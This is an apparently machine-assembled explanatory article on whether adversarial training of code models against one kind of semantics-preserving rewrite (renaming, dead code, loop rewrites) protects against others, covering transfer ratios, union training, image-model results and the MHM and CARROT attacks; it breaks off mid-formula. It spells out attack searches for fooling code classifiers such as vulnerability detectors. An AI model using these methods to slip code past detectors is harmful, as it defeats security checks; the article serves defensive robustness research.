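# Does training a code model against one kind of program rewrite protect it against others?

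## Attack families and how transfer between them is measured

A neural code model is a neural network that predicts something about source code, such as a fitting name for a method or the presence of a security flaw. These predictions are often accurate on ordinary code, but small edits can make them wrong. For example, a model that recognised a sorting routine may mistake it for something else after one variable is renamed, even though the program still sorts. A *semantics-preserving transformation* is an edit that leaves a program's behaviour the same, and an attack is a search among such edits for one that makes the model wrong.

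The usual defence is to train the model on edited programs. There are endless ways to write the same computation, so a defender trains on a few kinds of edit and hopes the model will also resist the others. Since about 2020, researchers have run scattered experiments to measure, for example, whether a model hardened against renaming also copes better with rewritten loops or junk statements. Most of these experiments used models that are small by present standards.

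### What a code model takes in

Some models take a program as a sequence of tokens (keywords, names, operators and punctuation) in the order they appear in the file. CodeBERT, a Transformer pre-trained on code and English text, works this way. Others start from the abstract syntax tree that a parser builds from the source. Its inner nodes stand for constructs such as loops and assignments, and its leaves hold names and values. code2vec turns this tree into a collection of paths, each joining two leaves through the nodes between them (Rabin and Alipour, 2020, *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*). The model learns vectors for each path and its two ends, then combines all the paths, with learned weights, into one vector for the whole method.

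The experiments reuse the same few tasks. In method naming, the model gets the body of a method and predicts the name its author gave it. Program classification sorts programs by the problem they solve. Clone detection decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, vulnerability detection looks for security flaws, and summarisation produces a short description in English. For tasks with a definite right answer, *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) counts an attack as successful only if the model was right about the original code but is wrong about the edited version, and the edited version is still valid syntax and behaves as before. Summaries have no single right answer, so for them it counts an attack as successful only if the new summary's BLEU score, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, drops to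 zero.

These tasks are becoming dated. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) mostly lists tasks that involve writing, editing and repairing code, or agents that work across whole repositories.

### One function in five versions

This Java method adds up an array. It has 43 tokens, counting every bracket and semicolon.

```java
int total(int[] prices) {
    int sum = 0;
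    for (int i = 0; i < prices.length; i++) {
        sum += prices[i];
    }
    return sum;
}
```

*Identifier renaming* replaces the names of variables, parameters, fields or functions. Here `prices` becomes `buffer` and `sum` becomes `flag`:

```java
int total(int[] buffer) {
    int flag = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < buffer.length; i++) {
        flag += buffer[i];
    }
    return flag;
}
```

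Six tokens change without any token moving, so six leaves of the tree have new text but its structure stays the same. This is still a wide change for a path-based model, because every path ending at one of those leaves now has a different endpoint.

*Dead-code insertion* adds statements that never run or have no effect on the result:

```java
int total(int[] prices) {
    int offset = 0;
    int sum = 0;
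    for (int i = 0; i < prices.length; i++) {
        sum += prices[i];
    }
    return sum;
}
```

Five new tokens near the top shift the 34 tokens after them by five places. The tree gains one small branch under the method body. All the old paths remain, and new paths connect the added leaves to the old leaves.

A *structural rewrite* replaces or reorders statements or control flow with an equivalent form. Here a `while` loop takes the place of the `for` loop:

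```java
int total(int[] prices) {
    int sum = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < prices.length) {
        sum += prices[i];
        i++;
    }
    return sum;
}
```

There are still 43 tokens. Only `while` is new, though some of the others have changed order. The tree changes much more. The old loop node held an initialisation, a condition, an update and a body, and the new one holds only a condition and a body. The initialisation has moved up into the method body and the update down into the loop body. This kind of edit needs care because, as Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, if the loop body contained a `continue`, the plain conversion would skip the update and change what the program does.

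A *formatting change* alters whitespace, layout or comments only:

```java
int total(int[] prices) { int sum = 0;
  for (int i=0; i<prices.length; i++) { sum += prices[i]; }
  return sum; } // add up
```

Apart from the comment, the token sequence and the syntax tree are unchanged. Many models never receive such a change. Li, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation*, parse each program and feed their models tokens read from the tree, so spaces and line breaks should be removed before the model runs. A perfect score against reformatting would then be due to the parser and would not show that the model is robust. Language models that take raw text do receive layout. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) cites accuracy swings of up to 76 points from changes to spacing,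 delimiters and the order of options in a prompt, although those inputs were natural language, not programs.

Each of these four groups is an *attack family*, a set of transformations that change the same aspect of a program. The boundaries are a convention, and papers draw them differently. Li and colleagues group added and deleted comments with inserted and deleted statements. Du and colleagues combine log statements, dead code, swapped loops and reordered statements into one attack, StyleTransfer, which spans two families. A column headed "insertion" or "style" may therefore cover quite different edits in different papers.

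### The first attacks on names and dead code

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, worked out how to search for a damaging name. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, the number that measures how wrong it is. Their attack holds the weights still and adjusts the input to raise the loss. They write a variable's name as a vector $v$ with one entry for each word in the model's vocabulary, a 1 at the current name and 0 elsewhere, and compute

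$$v' = v + \eta \, \nabla_{v} J(\theta, x, y)$$

where $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $x$ the program, $y$ the correct label and $\eta$ a step size. The largest entry of $v'$ picks the replacement. The attack makes the substitution throughout the program, checks the prediction, and takes another step if the model is still right. A variant of the search steers towards a label of the attacker's choice. In one of their examples, code2vec recognised a method as `sort` with 98.54% confidence, and switched to `contains` with 99.97% confidence once `array` had become `ttypes`.

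Yefet and colleagues' dead-code attack declares one unused variable and runs the same search on its name. Under untargeted attacks, code2vec kept its correct answer in 6.00% of cases with renaming and 21.83% with dead code. When names were drawn at random, with the same number of tries, it kept its correct answer in 34.10% and 54.90% of cases, respectively. They suspect that renaming does more harm because a real variable occurs in several places and the unused one only once. The inserted statement always has the same form, so the search optimises only a name in both attacks.

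### Training against an attack

*Adversarial training* means training on transformed programs chosen to raise the model's loss. If $\Delta(x)$ is the set of edits that the defender considers for program $x$, and $T$ the training set, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in T} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} J(\theta, \delta(x), y)$$

The inner maximization is a search for the edit that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that edited program. A different edit may then be the most harmful, so the search must be repeated. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible because the number of equivalent programs grows exponentially, so in practice a short search is used to approximate it.

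*Data augmentation* skips the search. It draws edits from a fixed or random rule $Q$ that does not depend on the model:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in T} \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim Q(x)} \, J(\theta, \delta(x), y)$$

This takes much less compute, but the model will already handle most of the edits it draws. Using either method on several families at once is called *union training*, and the defender must then choose whether to minimise the average loss across the families or the worst loss.

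Yefet and colleagues minimised the ordinary loss and the loss on attacked programs together, with a single search step per example, which made training about three times slower. Robustness to untargeted renaming rose from 6.0% to 68.80%, and robustness to dead code rose from 22.83% (21.83% elsewhere in the paper) to 99.33%. The search used in training, as they define it, renames existing variables, so training on one attack protected the model better against a different attack than against the one it trained on. This apparent transfer is limited by how similar the attacks are. The dead code here is only an unused variable with an odd name, and a model that has stopped relying heavily on any one name can resist both attacks. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about inserted branches or loops. It also lacks a model trained on dead code alone, which is needed to measure how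 much of the available protection carried over.

### Which rewrites hurt an undefended model

Training can recover only the performance that an attack removes, so its benefit should be judged against the damage to an undefended model. Li and colleagues implemented 27 transformations for Java and 24 for Python, in five groups, and tested them on six-layer Transformers that they trained from scratch on open-source code. The table gives the relative change in score, in per cent, for Java and then Python. Completion and search use mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the model places the right answer nearer the top of its list; summarisation uses BLEU.

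| Group of edits | Code completion | Code search | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (loops, branches) | −0.81 / −0.65 | −0.52 / −0.49 | +0.81 / −0.90 |
| Insertion and deletion | −10.62 / −12.45 | −26.77 / −23.34 | −5.31 / −5.21 |
| Statement grammar (`x+=1` to `x=x+1`) | −1.66 / −1.72 | +0.30 / −0.87 | −0.40 / −0.41 |
| Token grammar (`True` to `1`) | −1.02 / −3.19 | −0.14 / −10.46 | −0.63 / −1.41 |
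| Identifiers | −9.54 / −8.73 | −42.21 / −38.22 | −8.02 / −4.83 |

Changing names and inserting or deleting statements do nearly all the damage, while rewriting loops and branches does almost none. The journal version, *Understanding the robustness of transformer-based code intelligence via code transformation* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025), reports the same ranking. Comparisons between groups are a little rough because each group counts only the programs it can change. In Java completion, for example, the score before any edit was 0.7243 for the block group and 0.5925 for the insertion and deletion group. The edits also follow fixed rules, with no search for the edit that does the most damage.

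Adding the syntax tree to the model's input helps against insertion and deletion much more than against renaming. In Li and colleagues' tests on Java completion, it reduced the loss from insertion and deletion from 10.62% to 3.31%, but the loss from renaming only from 9.54% to 8.81%. The effect of junk code also depends on where it is inserted. At the front of a Python program it cut the search score by 88.19%, compared with 10.56% at the end, which is a larger difference than the one between most attack families.

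Path-based models give a different ranking. Rabin and Alipour counted how often code2vec changed its prediction after a rewrite. In the version trained on their smallest dataset, the prediction changed in 71.77% of cases after swapping two independent statements, 59.38% after exchanging loop types, 54.92% after renaming a variable and 39.97% after adding an unused statement. These figures include programs that the model had misnamed before the rewrite, which were the majority, so many of the changes were from one wrong name to another. I would not read the figures as loss of accuracy, and they are hard to compare directly with the table above.

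Most of this evidence concerns small models. Xu and colleagues extend it to 2026 by testing 51 transformations on 14 clone detectors, from older tree-based networks to prompted large language models. They group the transformations into redundancy (adding or removing code with no effect), replacement (which includes renaming and loop conversion) and reordering. On programs from a coding contest, CodeBERT's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell by 74.27 points under redundancy, 28.96 under replacement and 0.12 under reordering. With all 51 transformations together, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 98.48% to 57.55% on the same collection, and GPT-OSS-20B from 99.24% to 73.20%. These larger models were still vulnerable, although they lost less on this collection than the trained detectors did.

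Inserted code does some of its harm by making the input too long. CodeBERT cuts off input beyond a fixed length, and Xu and colleagues estimate that rewriting pushed 52.0% of the contest inputs they examined over that limit. In matched comparisons, 15.8% of the predictions on those inputs flipped, compared with 8.8% for inputs that still fit. Adversarial training cannot recover the code that was cut off, because the model never receives it.

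### The cross-attack matrix and the transfer ratio

A *cross-attack matrix* has training attacks in the rows, test attacks in the columns and the model's score in each cell. It needs a row for the model with no adversarial training and a column for the *clean score*, the score on unmodified programs. The clean column shows whether a defense makes the model less accurate on ordinary programs. When Yefet and colleagues removed variable names from both training and test programs, code2vec became 100% robust to both of their attacks, but its F1 on clean programs fell from 100 to 90.40. The starting F1 was 100 because they tested only on programs that the original model got right.

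Here is an invented matrix, with accuracy in per cent:

| Trained against | Clean | Renaming | Dead code | Loop rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 40 | 50 | 84 |
| Renaming | 88 | 70 | 62 | 87 |
| Dead code | 89 | 46 | 80 | 83 |
| Loop rewrite | 90 | 41 | 52 | 86 |

The *transfer ratio* compares the gain from training on the wrong attack with the gain from training on the right one. Writing $s_B$ for the score under attack $B$,

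$$R(A \to B) = \frac{s_B(\text{trained on } A) - s_B(\text{untrained})}{s_B(\text{trained on } B) - s_B(\text{untrained})}$$

where "untrained" means without adversarial training. From renaming to dead code the ratio is (62 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.4, so renaming delivers 40% of the protection that training on dead code itself would give. In the opposite direction it is (46 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.2. Transfer need not be symmetric. As long as the denominator is positive, a ratio below zero means *negative transfer*: the training left the model weaker against $B$ than no such training would.

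In the last column, the ratio from renaming to the loop rewrite is (87 − 84) / (86 − 84) = 1.5, which looks like training on renaming protects better than training on the loop rewrite itself. The ratio from dead code is (83 − 84) / (86 − 84) = −0.5, which looks like harm. Both ratios have a denominator of only two points, while the standard error of a single score near 85% is about 1.1 points on a test set of 1,000 programs. If the loop-trained model had scored 85 instead of 86, the ratios would have been 3 and −1, and if it had scored 84, they would have been undefined.

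In the study by Li and colleagues, rewritten blocks lowered the sequence model's score by less than 1% on every task. Training could therefore recover almost nothing, and a transfer ratio computed from those scores would be mostly noise. For this reason, the gains in points should be reported alongside any ratio.

### Four choices that decide what a matrix shows

Training edits can be chosen at random or by searching for the worst case. In experiments by Yefet and colleagues, code2vec was right about six times as often with random names as with searched ones, so a model trained on random names has mostly seen the easier cases. If the test attack then uses a search, poor transfer may only mean that the training edits were mild. The diagonal of the matrix, where the training and test edits are of the same kind, helps to check this. If training on renaming barely helps against renaming, the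 other cells in that row are weak evidence about transfer. The amount of editing also matters. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program repair, renames one identifier per program to control the strength of the edit, while Li and colleagues replace variable names with placeholders such as `var1`.

An experimenter can rerun the attack on each trained model (*re-attack*) or reuse a fixed set of adversarial examples made against the original model. The fixed set takes less compute but makes the defence look better than it is. Each example exploits a weak spot of one particular network, and Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their examples carried over between models trained on the same data. Retraining with no defence might therefore make many of them fail. Suppose that this adds 20 points to every trained row of the invented matrix. The ratio from renaming to dead code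 becomes (12 + 20) / (30 + 20) = 0.64 instead of 0.4. Adding the same bonus to all the trained models pushes any ratio between 0 and 1 closer to 1, which makes transfer look better than it is. An experimenter without enough compute to re-attack can at least retrain a control model on ordinary programs and score it on the same fixed set.

Transformed programs can be added to the original training data or replace it. Yefet and colleagues tested something close to both. Training on original and attacked programs together gave 68.80% robustness to renaming and a clean F1 of 94.98, while training an already finished model for one pass on attacked programs alone gave 13.59% and 85.12. The two runs also differ in how long the model trained on attacked programs, so the gap can't be attributed to mixing alone. Adding data introduces another confound because the model gets more examples and usually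 more updates than the baseline. Padding the baseline's training data with duplicates of the original programs would correct for this.

The remaining choice is whether the test transformation also occurs in training or is *held out*. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) reports that earlier papers commonly found better scores on test data changed in the same way as the training data, and examines whether the gain extends to data changed in other ways. This matters for union training because testing a model on the same eight transformations it was trained on doesn't show how it would handle a ninth. Holding out can mean leaving out a whole family or only one way of carrying out a familiar edit, and even the narrower version may be a real test. Xu and colleagues converted the same `for` loops into `while` loops and into `do-while` loops and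 gave both versions to CodeBERT. F1 fell by similar amounts, 0.90 and 1.06 points, but only 38% of the pairs that the model newly got wrong under either version were wrong under both. They propose holding out such variants during training as future work.

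## Why robustness to one change need not carry over to another

Researchers studied whether robustness transfers between attacks in image classifiers before they studied it in code models. Attacks on image classifiers alter pixels instead of source text, but the defender uses the same min-max training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained each model against one type of attack, then tested it against all of them.

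### Five ways to alter an image

Their classifier was ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on 100 classes of the photo collection ImageNet. Three of the five attack types add noise to the pixel values and differ in how they measure its size. The $L_\infty$ attack limits the change to any one pixel value, so the noise can spread thinly over the whole image. The $L_1$ attack limits the total size of the changes, so the noise can concentrate on a few pixels. The $L_2$ attack limits the Euclidean length of the change and lies in between. The JPEG attack alters the numbers that JPEG compression uses to represent an image, and elastic deformation shifts pixels smoothly, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched.

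With six or seven sizes per type, there were 32 attacks. Kang and colleagues attacked each trained model again, using more search steps than in training.

The range of attack sizes matters because a very weak attack has little effect on any model and a very strong one defeats them all, so neither shows a difference between defences. The researchers therefore chose ranges whose smallest size barely reduced accuracy after training, and whose largest size either reduced it heavily despite training or would confuse a person. When they deliberately used badly matched ranges, the $L_1$ and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were. The same could happen with code if an experimenter compared one renamed variable with twenty inserted statements.

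Robustness to elastic deformation transferred poorly. Training against larger deformations generally raised accuracy against large deformations but lowered it against all the other attacks. The baseline seems to be training against smaller deformations rather than no adversarial training, so this may not be negative transfer in the strict sense. Training on $L_2$ noise transferred better. It protected slightly less against $L_\infty$ noise than training on $L_\infty$ noise did, but more against every other attack.

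### When two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether better training could remove such conflicts, and proved that in one simple setting it can't. An input has a label $y$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature $x_0$ and $d$ weak features:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

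Each weak feature is almost pure noise, but with $\alpha = 2$, the sign of their sum matches the label about 97.7% of the time.

A classifier that uses only $x_0$ is unaffected by small noise on the other features, but an $L_1$ attack of size 2 can reverse $x_0$ by changing that feature alone. A classifier that uses the sum is barely affected by a change to one feature, but $L_\infty$ noise of size $2\eta$, which is tiny when $d$ is large, moves the mean of every weak feature from $y\eta$ to $-y\eta$.

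No classifier, however clever, can resist both attacks. The $L_\infty$ noise leaves the strong feature of inputs labelled $+1$ equal to $+1$ with probability $p_0$, but shifts the mean of their weak features to $-\eta$. Reversing the strong feature of inputs labelled $-1$ makes it equal $+1$ with probability $p_0$, and their weak features already have mean $-\eta$. The two groups of attacked inputs therefore have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any increase in a classifier's accuracy on one group lowers its accuracy on the other by the same amount. Its error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 1/2, which is no better than always answering $+1$.

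For spatial shifts, Tramèr and Boneh place the features on a grid and draw $x_0$ from a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance $1/\alpha^2$. A small rotation or shift can move $x_0$ to any of $N$ positions, for example 49 if the image may move by up to three pixels each way. A classifier that looks for $x_0$ in its usual place resists pixel noise, but a shift can hide $x_0$ among the weak features. Ignoring all $N$ positions makes the classifier robust to shifts, but it must then rely on the weak features, which the noise reverses. They prove that the average error over the two attacks is at least

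$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

so the two kinds of robustness nearly exclude each other, and more completely as $N$ grows.

### Training against several attacks at once

Union training can minimise either the average loss over the attacks or the worst loss. If $\Delta_i(x)$ is the set of changes that attack $i$ may make to input $x$, and there are $n$ attacks, the average objective is

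$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in T} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta_i(x)} J(\theta, \delta(x), y)$$

and the worst-case objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in T} \; \max_{1 \le i \le n} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta_i(x)} J(\theta, \delta(x), y)$$

Training on the average objective can reduce a model's robustness to one attack if robustness to the others improves enough. The worst-case objective uses only the most harmful version of each input, which corresponds to an attacker who picks whichever attack works. Both objectives require an example from every attack for every input, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks, $n$.

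Tramèr and Boneh tried both on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photos. The table shows the percentage of test images that a model classified correctly under both attacks in the pair. The ceiling is the lower of two scores, each from a model specialised for one of the attacks and tested against that attack.

| Attacks | Best model trained on one attack | Average loss | Worst loss | Ceiling |
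|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $L_\infty$ noise and spatial | 0.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ noise and spatial | 8.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ noise | 53.1 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 66.2 |

Union training did better than training on any single attack, but stayed five to eight points below the ceiling. Results for the two objectives differed by at most 1.7 points, which is small for a test on 1,000 images.

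Transfer ratios calculated from the CIFAR-10 scores depend heavily on which two types of change are compared and in which direction. The ratio is 0.75 from $L_1$ to $L_\infty$ noise, but about 0.28 from $L_\infty$ to $L_1$. Between $L_\infty$ noise and spatial changes, it is close to zero in both directions.

An attacker can also combine attacks on one input. Mixing weaker noise with a smaller rotation or shift lowered the worst-loss model's CIFAR-10 score from 65.7% to 56.0%, although the model had trained against both. Code attackers can likewise rename variables and rewrite a loop in the same program.

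A model can appear robust to a new kind of change because the attack used to test it is flawed. On MNIST, a model trained only on $L_\infty$ noise appeared to resist $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks that followed the gradient of the loss, but attacks that used only the model's outputs broke it easily. The model had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so the gradient was zero where the gradient-based attacks needed it to guide their search.

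### Multi-attack training since 2019

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) merges the separate searches into one that tries a step of each noise type and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Progress since then has been gradual. *RAMP* (2024) reports up to 53.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under all three noise types and 29.1% on ImageNet, and *S2O* (2026) claims a new best on CIFAR-10 by adding a further penalty to that framework. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports tests on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where the merged search from 2019 reached 35.84% and a new method that routes each image among several expert networks reached 39.65%.

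Those scores cover only pixel noise. Later in 2019, Kang, Sun and colleagues found in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that existing defences gave little protection against attacks not used in training. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tests defences against nine attack types at 20 strengths and ranks them separately by average and worst-case performance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) addresses attacks that appear after deployment. Plain fine-tuning on a new attack may lose protection against old ones, so the paper's method adds a penalty on how far an attack can move the model's outputs.

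Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made the widest recent comparison of how training an image model on one attack affects its robustness to others, in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. They used 21 attacks, including fog, blur and JPEG artefacts. They started with a CIFAR-10 model that already resisted $L_\infty$ noise, fine-tuned it on one attack at a time for three epochs (passes through the training data), and measured how its robustness to the others changed. Training on noise helped against most of the other attacks, but training on most of those attacks reduced robustness to noise. Overall, the losses slightly outweighed the gains.

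Part of that loss comes from the model forgetting its earlier noise training, so a model without such training would not have that part of the loss. Training on some attacks also made the model less robust to those same attacks, which suggests that three epochs were too few for a stable result.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of union methods is more useful to a defender. Computing all 21 attacks at every update gave a weighted average robustness of 51.46% and took about 47,200 seconds. Drawing one attack at random per update gave 51.41% in about 2,400 seconds. Their own method, which favours attacks whose recent use has reduced the losses, reached 51.79%. Random sampling therefore gave nearly the same average robustness as the other two methods, although an average can hide a single attack that still succeeds often.

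### Two cues in a program

The same conflict can arise in code. In this invented example, a classifier must distinguish sorting routines from searching routines, with equal numbers of each. The variable names indicate the correct class for 95% of programs, and the loop structure does so for 80%, independently of the names. Renaming the variables can make the names indicate either class, and a structural edit can do the same for the loop structure.

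Ordinary training favours the name cue. Even when the two cues disagree, the names are more likely to be right, so adding the structural cue would not help. Training against renaming makes the names useless and moves the classifier to the structural cue. Accuracy, in per cent, changes as follows:

| Training | Cue used | Clean | Renaming | Structural edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Names | 95 | 0 | 95 |
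| Against renaming | Structure | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Robustness to renaming rises by 80 points, and robustness to structural edits falls by 95. The transfer ratio from renaming to structural edits is undefined, because robustness to structural edits can't improve on what ordinary training gives. Union training can't fix the loss, because no rule based on these two cues can average more than 50% over the two attacks, by the same argument as in the noise proof. The name cue averages 47.5% and the structural cue 40%, while always answering "sort" gives 50%.

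Suppose there is also a third independent cue, such as which operations the program applies to its data, that neither edit can change and that is right for 82% of programs. Ordinary training still relies on the names, but training against renaming now moves the classifier to the third cue, because the structural cue is right for only 80%. The classifier then scores 82% on clean programs and under both attacks. Under structural edits, this is 13 points lower than with ordinary training, but the drop on clean programs is the same, so the structural attack no longer does any harm.

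If the third cue were right for only 70% of programs, a classifier trained against renaming would still rely on the structural cue and remain vulnerable to structural edits. With union training, it would rely on the third cue and score 70% under both attacks. Union training removes the conflict if a stable cue is better than guessing, but training against renaming alone removes it only if that cue is also the most accurate one left.

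### Where the theorem does not fit code

The proof for noise assumes that attacks can make inputs with opposite labels indistinguishable. Semantics-preserving transformations cannot do this when the label depends only on what the program does. If they turned a sorting routine and a searching routine into the same source text, that text would have to both sort and search. In principle, then, a classifier that labels programs by behaviour can resist every family of these transformations. The two-cue classifier reaches its limit only because it ignores the rest of the program.

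Training may still fail to find such a classifier, since no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way. Method naming also leaves less room for such a classifier, because a person chose the name used as the label, and the variable names may hold information about that choice that the program's behaviour does not.

In the theorem, each attack can also override the features it targets. Many code edits are much weaker, including the loop and branch rewrites that Li and colleagues tested. If structural edits could reverse the structural cue in only 10% of programs, the classifier trained against renaming would score 72% under them instead of 0%. That is still 23 points below the ordinary classifier, but the gap is already 15 points on clean programs.

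In the theorem on spatial shifts, the weak features are interchangeable, so moving them loses no information. But the order of statements in a program usually matters, and the attacker may use only reorderings that preserve behaviour. Code attacks also overlap more than the two attacks in the noise proof, which helps explain why training code2vec on renaming also protected it against inserted dead code.

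### Evidence from malware and spam

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested whether robustness to one attack transfers to another in detectors that classify program files. Training against an attack that rewrites the file while preserving its structure gave no protection against pixel-style noise on the detector's input, and training against the noise did not consistently help against the rewriting attack. The two attacks have very little in common, so the result is weak evidence about more similar changes, such as renaming and adding dead code.

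In a study of spam messages, training against some edits carried over better to similar edits than to a more distant one. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, a pre-trained language model, on messages with extra letters or invisible characters, then tested it on seven kinds of edit held out from training. On the five that also alter visible letters or words, for example by adding a space or swapping two letters, it was at most 2.3 points behind a model trained on the full set of attacks. It was 19.8 points behind on homoglyphs, which are look-alike characters from other scripts, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a".

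Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers between edits of the same class but much less well to other edits. The scores before adversarial training make this less clear. The table gives the percentage of attacked spam that BERT still caught.

| Test attack | No adversarial training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on full set | Share of gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added space (same class) | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 0.50 |
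| Reversed text order (other class) | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 0.66 |
| Homoglyphs (other class) | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 0.66 |

The last column is like a transfer ratio, but its reference model was trained on the full set instead of the test attack alone. By this measure, the training carried over better to homoglyphs than to added spaces. The other four edits of the same class had shares of about 0.9 or higher, but full training had improved results on each by less than four points. The test messages came from 300 originals, so one standard error is about one point. The gap for homoglyphs is large mainly because that attack did by far the most damage to begin with.

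The test also reused messages altered in earlier attacks instead of attacking each model anew. More seriously, the experimenters altered only spam, both in training and in testing, so BERT could have improved by learning that strange characters mean spam. A vulnerability detector trained on transformed versions of only the vulnerable programs could similarly learn that signs of the transformation mean a program is vulnerable.

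## Renaming against statement-level edits: the CARROT experiments

The code2vec experiment didn't train a model on dead code alone, so it couldn't show how much of the available protection came from training on renaming. CARROT, a framework for attacking and hardening code models published in 2022, includes the missing comparison. Its developers trained models on renaming alone, on statement-level edits alone, and on both, then attacked every trained model again.

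CARROT has one attack that renames identifiers (I-CARROT) and one that edits statements (S-CARROT). *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023), which used CARROT as a baseline, lists four variants, which either rename identifiers or insert dead code, guided by the model's gradient or at random. S-CARROT is therefore a dead-code attack, and the experiments provide no evidence about rewritten loops or branches.

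### Two tasks and two small models

The main dataset, OJ (Open Judge), holds 52,000 C and C++ programs submitted to a programming site, 500 for each of 104 problems. The model must identify which problem a program solves. The second task, OJClone, uses pairs of OJ programs. A pair is a clone if both programs solve the same problem, and there are about 14 non-clone pairs for every clone pair.

The CARROT experiments applied adversarial training to two models, an LSTM and ASTNN. The LSTM is a recurrent network that processes a program token by token and carries a running memory along the sequence. ASTNN processes the program's syntax tree. Both predate the large pre-trained models, and the LSTM learned about code only from the training set.

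### Renaming by random sampling: MHM

One of the renaming attacks in the matrix is older than CARROT. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, introduced the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, or MHM, which needs only the model's output probabilities. It starts from a program that the model classifies correctly and repeats these steps:

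1. Pick at random one identifier that the program declares.
2. Draw a set of candidate names from the vocabulary, leaving out names that the program already uses, and pick one at random.
3. Replace the old name with the new one throughout the program.
4. Run the model on the result and decide whether to keep the change.
5. If the change stays and the model is now wrong, save the program as an adversarial example.

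The decision in step 4 is partly random. If $C(x)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$ for the current program $x$, and $x'$ is the renamed program, MHM keeps the change with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1, \; \frac{1 - C(x')[y]}{1 - C(x)[y]}\right\}$$

Suppose the model is 99% sure of the correct class. A new name that lowers this to 97% gives a fraction of 0.03/0.01 = 3, so MHM always keeps it. A name that raises it to 99.5% gives 0.005/0.01 = 0.5, so MHM keeps it half the time. Accepting some names that raise the model's confidence helps the search escape a set of names where no single replacement would lower it.

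For each model, Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 OJ programs that the model had classified correctly. MHM fooled the LSTM on 71.3% of them and ASTNN on 92.1%. An attack designed for English text fooled the LSTM more often, on 92.5%, but only 11.1% of its successful examples were still valid programs.

For the defence, they generated 2,000 adversarial examples from the 38,924 training programs, added them to the originals, trained new models from scratch and ran MHM again.

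| Model | Clean accuracy | Programs on which MHM succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 92.9 | 71.3 |
| LSTM, adversarially trained | 94.0 | 46.4 |
| ASTNN | 98.2 | 92.1 |
| ASTNN, adversarially trained | 98.1 | 54.7 |

So the training helped against the attack it used, at almost no cost in clean accuracy, though MHM still succeeded about half the time.

Their explanation concerns the names themselves. One OJ program contained a variable called `sushu`, the Chinese word for "prime number" in Latin letters, which is strong evidence about which problem the program solves. The model gave the wrong answer after MHM renamed the variable to `maxindex`. Names may matter even more in this dataset than in ordinary code, because Zhang and colleagues had removed the comments and replaced all strings and numbers with placeholders. Renamed copies in the training data weaken the link between names and problems,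 so the model is less likely to rely on it. This should help against any renaming attack, but there is no obvious reason for it to help much against an inserted statement.

The number of added examples also matters. Zhang and colleagues tried between 1,000 and 3,000, and found that beyond a certain point, adding more tended to make the models more robust but less accurate. They chose 2,000 as a compromise.

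### Renaming guided by the gradient: I-CARROT

MHM proposes names without guidance and must run the model to test each one. I-CARROT, like the renaming attack on code2vec, uses the model's gradient to choose more promising names, which requires access to the weights.

A network represents each token as a vector, called an embedding. Suppose the attacker wants to replace name $s$, which occurs at the positions in $P$, with name $t$. To a first approximation, the loss changes by

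$$J(x') - J(x) \approx \sum_{p \in P} (e_t - e_s)^{\top} \nabla_{e_p} J$$

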